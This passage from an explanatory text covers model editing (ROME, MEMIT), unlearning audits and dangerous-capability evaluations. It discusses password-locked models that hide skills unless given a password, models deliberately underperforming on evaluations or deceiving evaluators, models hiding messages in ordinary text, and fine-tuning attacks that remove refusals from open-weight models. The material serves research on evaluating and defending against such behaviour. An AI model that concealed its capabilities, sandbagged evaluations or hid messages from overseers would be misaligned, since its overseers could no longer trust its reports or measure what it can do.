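If that is right, changing one of these MLPs should change the fact the model recalls. Rank-one model editing (ROME), from the same paper, treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a table of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of numbers W receives as input when the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", and the value W*k* is what the MLP adds to the hidden state.

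To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor averages the key over several short random texts that end in the building's name, which gives k\*. The editor then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. For any key *k*, the edit changes the layer's output by

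(v\* − Wk\*) · s(k), with s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

For the Space Needle's key, s is 1 and the output becomes exactly v\*. For an unrelated subject, s should be close to 0. The formula replaces this layer's entire output for the Space Needle's key but does not change the weights of any other layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more likely than the new one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best around the 18th layer, close to where tracing had found the largest effects, so the editing results seemed to confirm the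 tracing.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It calculates what the hidden state after layer 8 should be, then closes the gap one layer at a time. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes about the same amount. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 99% of cases, and in 89% when the prompts were reworded. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on both measures, which is the score expected by chance.

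### Editing where the fact is not

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

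They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score:

(P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a larger tracing effect had slightly *lower* rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the scores they could predict:

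| Predicting from | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The table makes the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from edits to that layer, leaving little else for tracing to predict.

But the same researchers also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one that changed a single layer and one that changed five. They gave all four methods other tasks too, such as making the true answer less likely, making it more likely, or producing it from a noised subject. Results varied more across these tests, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, while tracing added at most 3.2 points. Even on the noised-subject task, which most resembles tracing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better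 than following the tracing result. This conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for another way of locating facts and for success on reworded prompts.

A successful edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, since the same edit usually works at layer 17 too. Hase and colleagues suggest that one layer can override the others, because every layer adds to the same running hidden state and a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. But they see a problem with this explanation, since swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so the layer where information enters should matter.

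Tracing and editing may also show different things. The hidden state at layer 15 contains what all the layers up to that point have added, so restoring it can't show which of them supplied "Seattle". Tracing shows where information passes during one kind of prompt, here a short sentence that names the subject and then prompts for the answer. A prompt such as "Seattle's best-known tower is" would have a different subject and might well give a different trace.

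That could also explain why the original results seemed to agree. Middle layers may be a good place to edit almost any fact, because the model has combined the parts of the subject's name by then and later layers have not yet used the result. Average tracing effects and average editing success would then peak in similar layers, even if tracing an individual fact gave no information about where to edit it.

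### One edit, several questions

Whether an edit appears to have worked depends on the question asked, as with unlearning. ROME and MEMIT both change a fact in only one direction, much like the reversal curse in ordinary training, so reversed questions usually need a separate edit.

Editing one fact about a subject can also change a model's answers to other questions about that subject. In a sentence that begins with "The Space Needle", the key is the same whatever the rest of the sentence asks, so an edit meant for the building's location can affect questions about its architect. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that MEMIT-edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70–75% of questions about other properties of the subject, compared with 2–6% for unedited models. Part of this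 effect comes from the large steps most editing methods take when searching for the new value. On a Llama model, using smaller steps reduced the problem more than a method designed to prevent it.

Many tests of editing also give the model too much help by using teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all of the answer's tokens in a single pass. Suppose an edit should make a model say that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong name is still given "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", and gets credit for the surname. These tests also ignore anything the model would have written after the answer.

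Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes its own answer and another language model judges it. For questions that Llama-3-8B had got wrong before editing, the results were:

| Editing method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (a corrected version) | 99% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% |
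| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 100% | 56% |
| WISE, which adds a separate memory | 91% | 12% |
| GRACE, which also adds a memory | 100% | 2% |

Models edited with WISE and GRACE often gave the right answer and then wrote something false, so their low scores don't mean that the edits had no effect. These scores also lower the paper's main result, an average success rate of 38.5% for six methods on Llama-2-7B. Without WISE and GRACE, the average is 52%, still far below the roughly 96% that earlier papers reported. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%.

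A more realistic test can also make editing look better. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but earlier studies had found that edited models rarely drew such conclusions. Those studies usually had the model complete a long phrase immediately. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited models questions as an ordinary chat user would, and had a language model grade how well the replies fitted the new fact. Models edited with ROME scored 66 out of 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 55 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the unedited models scored 6 and 3.

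In 81% of its correct answers, the edited Qwen model stated the intermediate fact before drawing the conclusion. Once a model has written that the Space Needle is in Paris, it can name the country using only its ordinary knowledge of Paris. So the edit can support reasoning, but the result doesn't show that it changed what the weights store about the fact's consequences. The edit also didn't always help, as 57% of the replies got full marks and 24% got none.

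Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found less favourable results when they tested what they call belief depth, including whether a new fact carries over to related contexts. Direct edits to the weights failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on generated documents that agreed with the new fact often succeeded, but beliefs that contradicted basic world knowledge were still brittle.

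### Getting the old answer back

Even an edit that passes all these tests may leave the old fact in the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as the US president. The edited model answered Biden again when the prompt began by asking whether Joe Biden was the president. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, models edited with ROME gave the old answer in 38–62% of cases, depending on how the prompt opened, and models edited with AlphaEdit, a later method, did so in up to 73%. These aren't overall failure rates, because the researchers had selected cases that showed the problem.

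The openings are also a poor test of what the weights retain, because they name or describe the old answer. A model that had never heard of Biden might copy the name from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals partly to attention in later layers and concluded that this attention holds the original knowledge, but attention that only copied the name might look much the same. Trying the same openings on a model that never learned the fact would help show which explanation is right.

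*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* has better evidence. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered old answers from edited models without using the original weights or any information about the edit. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, which one can order by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

An edit has to be strong to change the answer, so it tends to show up among the largest components. The researchers deleted these from the edited matrix and repeated the original prompt. For 310 ROME edits, the best results were:

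| Model | Components deleted | Old answer came back | New answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 63% | 27% |

The percentages are slightly inflated, because they count only the first token of the answer and come from the best of 15 settings for each model. But deleting components can't add a fact to a model, such as where the Space Needle is, so the old facts must still have been in the weights. They may have been in the edited matrix, or in other layers that the edit had been overriding.

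Youssef and colleagues could also identify the answer an edit had inserted without asking about it. They trained one layer of a model on 600 edited matrices to name each inserted answer, with five meaningless tokens as the only prompt. For new ROME edits, the method was right 91–99% of the time across the four models. This is unusually close to reading a fact directly from weights, but it probably works only because an edit leaves a much stronger mark than ordinary training does.

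A successful edit shows that the changed weights can control a model's answers to certain prompts. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. But it doesn't show that the old fact was stored in those weights, because editing other layers often works just as well. It also doesn't show that the old fact is gone, so someone who needs to remove hazardous knowledge shouldn't count an edit as removal.

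### Choosing the location during training

Developers can avoid searching for knowledge by deciding in advance where a model will learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside part of a network for unwanted material. When the model trains on that material, their method blocks or weakens the updates to the other weights in selected layers. After training, they delete the part they set aside.

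The main attraction is that the reserved weights also tend to learn from unwanted text that nobody has labelled. Once they predict such text well, there is little error left for the other weights to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

They tested gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more than data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after a correction for gradient routing's general loss of performance. Gradient routing's advantage therefore depends on imperfect labels, which are normal in a large training set.

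Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer and treats training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled as wanted, the model works with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to do without them.
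- Everything else trains the whole model as usual.

To measure how much unwanted knowledge is stored outside the weights meant to hold it, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish by deleting those weights. Afterwards, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the exposure had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

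They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of performance on general topics, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. SGTM required about 5–6% more computing power.

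Further training on a mixture of biology and other text then brought each model back to the biology performance of a model with nothing removed:

| Removal method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are close to reference models, since they never saw the articles labelled as biology. SGTM took as long as they did to recover biology knowledge, which is good evidence that little was left. RMU recovered it quickly, which suggests that most of it was still there. SGTM may have resisted retraining partly because it was a weaker model overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general performance. In the later stages of retraining, SGTM recovered at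 about the same rate as the weakly filtered model, so it seems about as resistant as filtering but not clearly more so.

Deleting weights is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone here than in an ordinary model, because training has forced the knowledge into those weights and the relearning test checks whether that worked. But a developer has to choose the subject before training, so the method can't be used on existing models. Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, and the results measure only how well the models predict biology text, not what they could help someone do.

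## What a dangerous-capability evaluation can conclude

A model can predict biology text well without being much use to someone trying to make a pathogen. Before a release, developers and regulators mostly want to know how much the model would help such a person, and they try to measure this with a dangerous-capability evaluation. Evaluators pick a harmful outcome, such as a cyberattack on a power company, set the model tasks that resemble steps towards it, and compare its score with a threshold. The score depends on the elicitation method, as the verdict on Harry Potter's owl did, but a wrong verdict here is much more serious.

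### Success under stated conditions

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that the company calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about) in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

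Both conditions concern what the model *can* do, so evaluators can establish either by finding one set-up in which the model does it. A later failure with different tools doesn't overturn that result, but the result applies only to the set-up in which they obtained it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds the qualifier "with the right tools and access" to its finding about Astra, and someone with only a chat window may get much less from the model.

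Let R be the best score the evaluators reach, and C the best score a particular adversary could reach with the same model. C is at least R if the adversary could do what the evaluators did. Sometimes the adversary can't. For example, evaluators often test a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing, and developers don't normally release that version.

A failed evaluation shows only that the evaluators didn't find a method that works within their elicitation budget. Repeated sampling can also bound the success rate, but only for the prompts and settings they used. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability, which means doing well on representative tasks, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A model that fails an evaluation hasn't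 exhibited the capability but may still possess it.

### When a failure becomes an upper bound

To decide that a release is safe, a developer needs the opposite inequality, C ≤ R, which means that the adversary can't do better than the evaluators did. The evaluators first have to specify who the adversary is and how much skill, time, money and access the adversary has, because nobody can bound what an unlimited adversary might achieve. They also need grounds for thinking that at least one method they tried works as well as any the adversary might use. Finally, they need reason to believe that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, since such a model could score badly however hard they worked.

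Comparing effort is fairly straightforward when there is only one attacker. If a team of biologists and programmers works full-time for two months and gets nothing useful from a model, an amateur with the same access will probably fail too. But developers usually face many attackers. Suppose each of 300 attackers independently has a 1% chance of finding a prompt that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 95%, and that attacker can then publish the prompt. An evaluation with only one attacker's chance of success would miss such a prompt 99% of the time, so evaluators have to match the attackers' combined effort.

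The bound also goes out of date, because people keep inventing better prompts, training methods and tools. A model that was safe against last year's methods may not be safe against this year's. If the weights are private, the developer can repeat the evaluation and withdraw the model if necessary. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the original evaluation would have to allow for methods that don't exist yet.

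It is easier to conclude that a model is safe when its score is well below the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and the evaluators reach 15%, they could have missed much of the model's capability and still be right to call it safe. At 55%, a slightly better prompt could change the verdict. But the margin only measures performance on the test tasks, so the evaluators still have to argue that those tasks are a good guide to the real harm.

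Fine-tuning is often the strongest elicitation method available, but a low score after fine-tuning isn't necessarily an upper bound on what the model can do. The training tasks have to be similar enough to the test tasks for the improvement to carry over. The training must also reward better performance. If a model could already write better exploits than the people who wrote its training examples, imitating those examples would teach it to do worse. Even good examples may be too few for the training to work. An experimenter can check how much these problems matter by deliberately hiding a skill in a model and then trying to recover it.

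### Models that need a password

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with what they call password-locked models. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. Without the password, an evaluator sees only the weaker performance. But the experimenters know the password, so they can measure how much is hidden and how much each method recovers:

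recovered share = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model solves 20% of problems when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning without it, the fine-tuning has recovered 75% of the hidden performance. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The locked models had about 7 billion weights. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, which fits the finding in *Bits That Count* that very little information can unlock a skill a model already has. MMLU took a few hundred examples. An MMLU answer is a letter from A to D, which supplies at most 2 bits, whereas a worked solution shows the model a lot about how to answer.

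The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the experimenters used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below what they could do with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had elicited Claude 3's capabilities in cybersecurity and weapons-related science by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they argue that their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such an evaluation. The problem should get worse as models become more capable than the people and models that write the demonstrations.

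Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked others as well, even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for evaluators, who can rarely write demonstrations for everything they worry about. However, training on a subject that had not been locked wasn't very effective. So evaluators who train a model on a harmless subject to avoid hazardous material may fail to bring out a hazardous skill the model has.

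Without good demonstrations, evaluators can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the experimenters trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. Methods of this kind recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults. They did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at it, because there were too few right answers to reward.

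This can fail abruptly as the locked model's success rate falls. If the model is right once in 100 attempts, a round of 640 attempts will almost certainly contain a right answer. If it is right once in 10,000, the chance is about 6% per round. If it is right once in a million, the chance of even one right answer in all 50 rounds is only 3%. Until a right answer appears, the training has nothing useful to reinforce, even though the model may fully have the skill.

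These experiments don't show how well prompts find hidden skills. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the lock against clever prompts, so a prompt that got past it wouldn't prove much.

### Natural and artificial hiding

Password-locked models can provide a number that evaluators otherwise have to guess, the probability *s* that a method will find a capability that is present. Suppose the evaluators think beforehand that a model has the capability with probability *p*, and suppose the method never reports a capability that isn't there. After a failure, the probability that the model has it is

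p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If the prior probability *p* that a model has a capability is 30%, and the chance *s* that the evaluation would elicit it if present is 90%, a failure to elicit it reduces the probability that the model has it to 4%. If *s* is 50%, the probability is still 18%. Two laboratories could therefore publish the same low score but be justified in very different levels of confidence that the model lacks the capability.

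A value of *s* measured on locked models may be too high for capabilities that nobody hid on purpose. A lock is a simple rule that checks for a password, so training may only need to disable that rule. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that the experimenters had often trained the model on the hidden skill shortly before locking it, which may have left the skill unusually easy to bring out. They add that the weak answers were imitations of strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

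They tested part of this worry with a toy task in which small networks, with 18 million weights, applied a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the task fully before being locked, and others learned it in locked form from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, but the number was still small. So skills may be harder to recover when a model learns them in locked form, though results from such small networks on a toy task can't show how much harder it would be in a large language model.

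Models also fail to show skills for reasons that a password lock doesn't imitate. GPT-5 couldn't recall some facts until it reasoned, and a small model recognised valid arguments fairly well but answered YES to everything. A model might also have every skill needed for a long task but lack the tools, or a scaffold (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps), and fine-tuning it on short answers wouldn't reveal what it could do with them. Recovering a password-locked skill is best treated as a minimum requirement for an elicitation method, because a method that meets it could still miss skills that nobody knows are there. If a method can't find even a deliberately planted skill, its results shouldn't reassure anyone about those unknown skills.

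### Changed weights as a guide to unseen prompts

Evaluators can't test prompts that attackers haven't invented yet. Che and colleagues investigated whether changing a model's activations or weights could indicate how well such prompts would work. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept eight versions from each training run, and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They tried 11 elicitation methods on each model, five that changed the prompt and six that changed activations or weights. None of the unlearning had prepared the models for the five prompt methods, so these methods could stand in for prompts that a developer hadn't foreseen.

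For the best version from some of the unlearning methods, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was:

| Model | Before elicitation | Best prompt method | Best change to activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR withstood tampering, as it was designed to. But it scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so it had lost much of its ability to write.

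Fine-tuning undid the other methods quickly. With at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, it removed more than 30 points of the effect of every unlearning method that had preserved the model's general abilities. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored over 25 points. Some of the training texts were biology papers, so fine-tuning could have retaught some of the knowledge, but one step seems far too little to teach a model that much biology.

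The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt method, which it had kept secret from the researchers developing the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Gentler changes, either deleting some of the less important weights or briefly training on ordinary Wikipedia text, recovered less, but they tended to recover more from models that were more vulnerable to prompts. Using four elicitation results to predict a model's worst result under prompting gave a correlation of 0.77 when all four came from prompt methods, and 0.83 when they could include changes to the model.

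There is some reason to expect this, because three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the 11 methods recovered from different models. This suggests that quite different methods exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues compare their approach to engineering, where a building has to withstand much heavier loads than its designers expect it to carry. Three factors are much simpler than 11 separate weaknesses, but the comparison is still imperfect because loads have a single scale of strength and elicitation methods don't.

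So the score after fine-tuning is a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts could do, but it can't prove an upper limit, because the "best prompt method" is only the best of those the researchers tried. On five models, the institute's method beat fine-tuning. In the first row of the table, too, prompting raised the original model to 75%, while nothing that changed its activations or weights got it above 71%. The 65 models also have limited variety, because they all come from one small model and most are versions from the same eight training runs. In a second experiment, with nine publicly available versions of Llama, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting. But nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of method predicted success with the other.

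The estimate can also be much too cautious. PB&J scored 32% under the best prompt and 64% under the best change to the model. If attackers can only type prompts, 64% may greatly overstate what they can get, and a developer who relied on it might hold back a model unnecessarily. If the weights are public, or if customers can fine-tune the model through an online service, 64% directly measures something an attacker could do.

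### System cards in 2026

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of the capability needed. Anthropic also ran its influence-campaign test on a helpful-only version of a later model, Mythos 5.1.

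The refusals are evidence about the safeguards and show almost nothing about capability, because a model can refuse a task whether or not it is able to do it. The helpful-only result is much more informative. It still shows only that the model failed under one elicitation budget, and a better scaffold might have raised the score. But "well below" suggests a wide margin, so a modest improvement in elicitation probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

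The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation. The practices it records include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cybersecurity tests, and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Five failures on a task are still compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt, so they can't support a claim that a persistent attacker would fail.

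*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the GPT-6 Astra system card, argues that OpenAI hasn't justified several of its claims about what the model can't do, including that it can't hide messages inside ordinary-looking text (steganography). This skill is particularly hard to rule out because there are countless ways to hide a message, and a model may be good at only a few of them. If the evaluator doesn't think of those, the model will score low despite having the skill.

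A card's results are also specific to the version of each test used. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. It added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. This is good practice because it shows readers that the test changed while the model stayed the same.

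### Models with published weights

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so an evaluation that uses only prompts leaves out the obvious attack. Developers haven't always tested for it. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention attempts to tamper with the models.

*TamperBench* (2026) is a set of shared tools for running such tests, including direct fine-tuning, fine-tuning that teaches a model to accept prompts designed to defeat refusals, and attacks in several languages. It measures how harmful the altered model's answers are and how well the model does on a general ability test. The ability test matters because training away a model's refusals can damage its abilities, and a model that agrees to write malicious software but can no longer program is less dangerous than its willingness suggests.

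*TamperBench* also puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, somebody may publish the weights of a model in 2027 that has cybersecurity skills like Astra's. Nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards, so the evaluation before release has to include fine-tuning and leave a wide margin for better methods developed later.

### The European code and outside evaluators

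The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) turns several of the premises for an upper bound into commitments. Companies that sign it agree to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, to give the model tools and scaffolds equivalent to those it will have in ordinary use, and to minimise the risk that it deceives its evaluators. The code lists fine-tuning among its techniques.

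The code is less definite about who the misusers are. Each company works out its own misuse scenarios and matches its elicitation to them, so a company that imagines a weak adversary can meet the standard with weak elicitation. The glossary precisely describes one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, but that definition concerns attacks on an organisation. The rules for evaluations also don't require anyone to test an elicitation method on a model with a known hidden skill. Adding that requirement would give regulators at least a rough value for *s*.

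Under the code, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to activations, gradients, logits, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should have engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The company must bring in qualified independent evaluators and can't store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

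There are two exceptions to the rule on outside evaluators. A company can go ahead without them if it has searched early enough and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty. It can also skip them if the new model is similar to an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on some quick benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. If poor elicitation lowers the new model's scores, the company can qualify for this second exception and avoid the outside evaluation that might have found the mistake. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but a company that doesn't know it has missed something can't easily tell how wide the margin should be.

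Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are not. The experts who led the drafting expected this part of the law to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For finding hidden capabilities, permission to fine-tune the model would be more useful than its source code, which describes how the model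 computes but doesn't contain what it has learned.

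## What an unlearning audit can certify

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a model may try to remove it by unlearning, and so may a developer that receives a request to delete someone's data. An auditor then has to report whether the model has forgotten the material, which could mean any of three things:

- The *ordinary-use claim*: the model won't show the knowledge to people who use it in the normal way.
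- The *budget claim*: nobody can make the model show the knowledge within a stated elicitation budget.
- The *no-trace claim*: the weights carry no trace of the knowledge, so nobody who studied them could do better than guess what the training documents said.

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Many sampled answers to realistic questions, from the version customers get | Revealing answers more often than the claim allows |
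| Budget | Failure of the strongest methods in the budget, with a reference model for comparison | A method in the budget that gets more from the model than from the reference model |
| No trace | Records of how the developer made the model | Recovery by any method that doesn't supply the answer |

The Zephyr model that had unlearned biology with RMU might have passed an audit of the ordinary-use claim. It would have failed an audit of the budget claim if the budget allowed fine-tuning, because brief training on web text restored most of its accuracy.

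### Erasure, copyright and hazardous knowledge

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The article doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains of the data, as Gulati and Wunder note in *Deletion You Can Check* (2026). The no-trace claim is closest to the everyday meaning of "erasure", but tests on the finished weights can't establish it. The ordinary-use claim is testable, but it can be true even if someone who has the weights and knows how could still extract the data.

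The purpose of unlearning also affects what must be removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) distinguishes unlearning for privacy, which aims to produce the model the developer would have got without particular records, from unlearning to remove a capability. A developer may have successfully erased a person's letter even if the model can still infer that person's home town from a newspaper article. But removing a paper that describes a hazardous laboratory step helps little if the model can still work out the step from ordinary textbooks. For hazardous knowledge, the budget claim matters most, and the budget must include fine-tuning if the weights are public.

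In copyright disputes, the relevant audit claim depends on the complaint. If a publisher objects that a model prints pages of a novel, the ordinary-use and budget claims apply, measured by word-for-word continuation. If the complaint is that the weights themselves contain a copy, tests of ordinary answers won't settle it. If the publisher objects to the developer having trained on the novel at all, unlearning can't undo that. Copyright also generally protects expression rather than facts, so a model that can name Harry Potter's owl doesn't necessarily infringe it. Chen and colleagues' *Open-MMUnlearning* includes a copyright benchmark that covers protected characters and logos but also background knowledge about them. A model could fail the background questions by answering them correctly, without reproducing any protected work.

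### Checking the test against a retrained model

Auditors of privacy claims often use membership inference to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. The usual measure is AUC, where 0.5 means the test can't separate the deleted records from records the model never saw. Auditors commonly take a score near 0.5 to mean that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

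Gulati and Wunder checked this reading with models that hadn't trained on the deleted records. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of them. With scientific abstracts, the retrained models scored 0.47, close to chance. With book excerpts, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, so an auditor would have rejected models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted texts. The comparison excerpts came from a different collection of books, and the test was probably detecting that difference. For one of the models, using comparison excerpts from the same collection as the deleted ones raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52.

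They therefore accept a membership test only if the retrained model scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on it. An unlearned model then has to meet three conditions at once:

- Its own membership score lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its loss on the deleted records has moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved it, and its loss on the retained records by no more than a fifth of that distance.
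- Its perplexity has risen by no more than 10% on either retained or new text.

None of the settings tested for three unlearning methods passed. For gradient ascent alternating with training on the retained texts, four of seven strengths gave an average membership score near chance, but these models' perplexity on retained text had risen at least twelvefold. An auditor who checked only membership would have passed these models because the damage to them had brought their scores near chance.

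A routine update that deleted nothing also moved the loss on the abstracts, by 13% as much as retraining did. An auditor who compares models before and after a deletion should therefore ask what else the developer changed in between. Even if a model meets all the conditions, a stronger membership test or an attempt to extract the text might still succeed.

### Keeping the material out of training

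A developer can support a stronger claim if the model never trains on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology papers, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, a weaker version sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

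The usual WMDP biology questions would have been a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and they showed no overall loss of general abilities.

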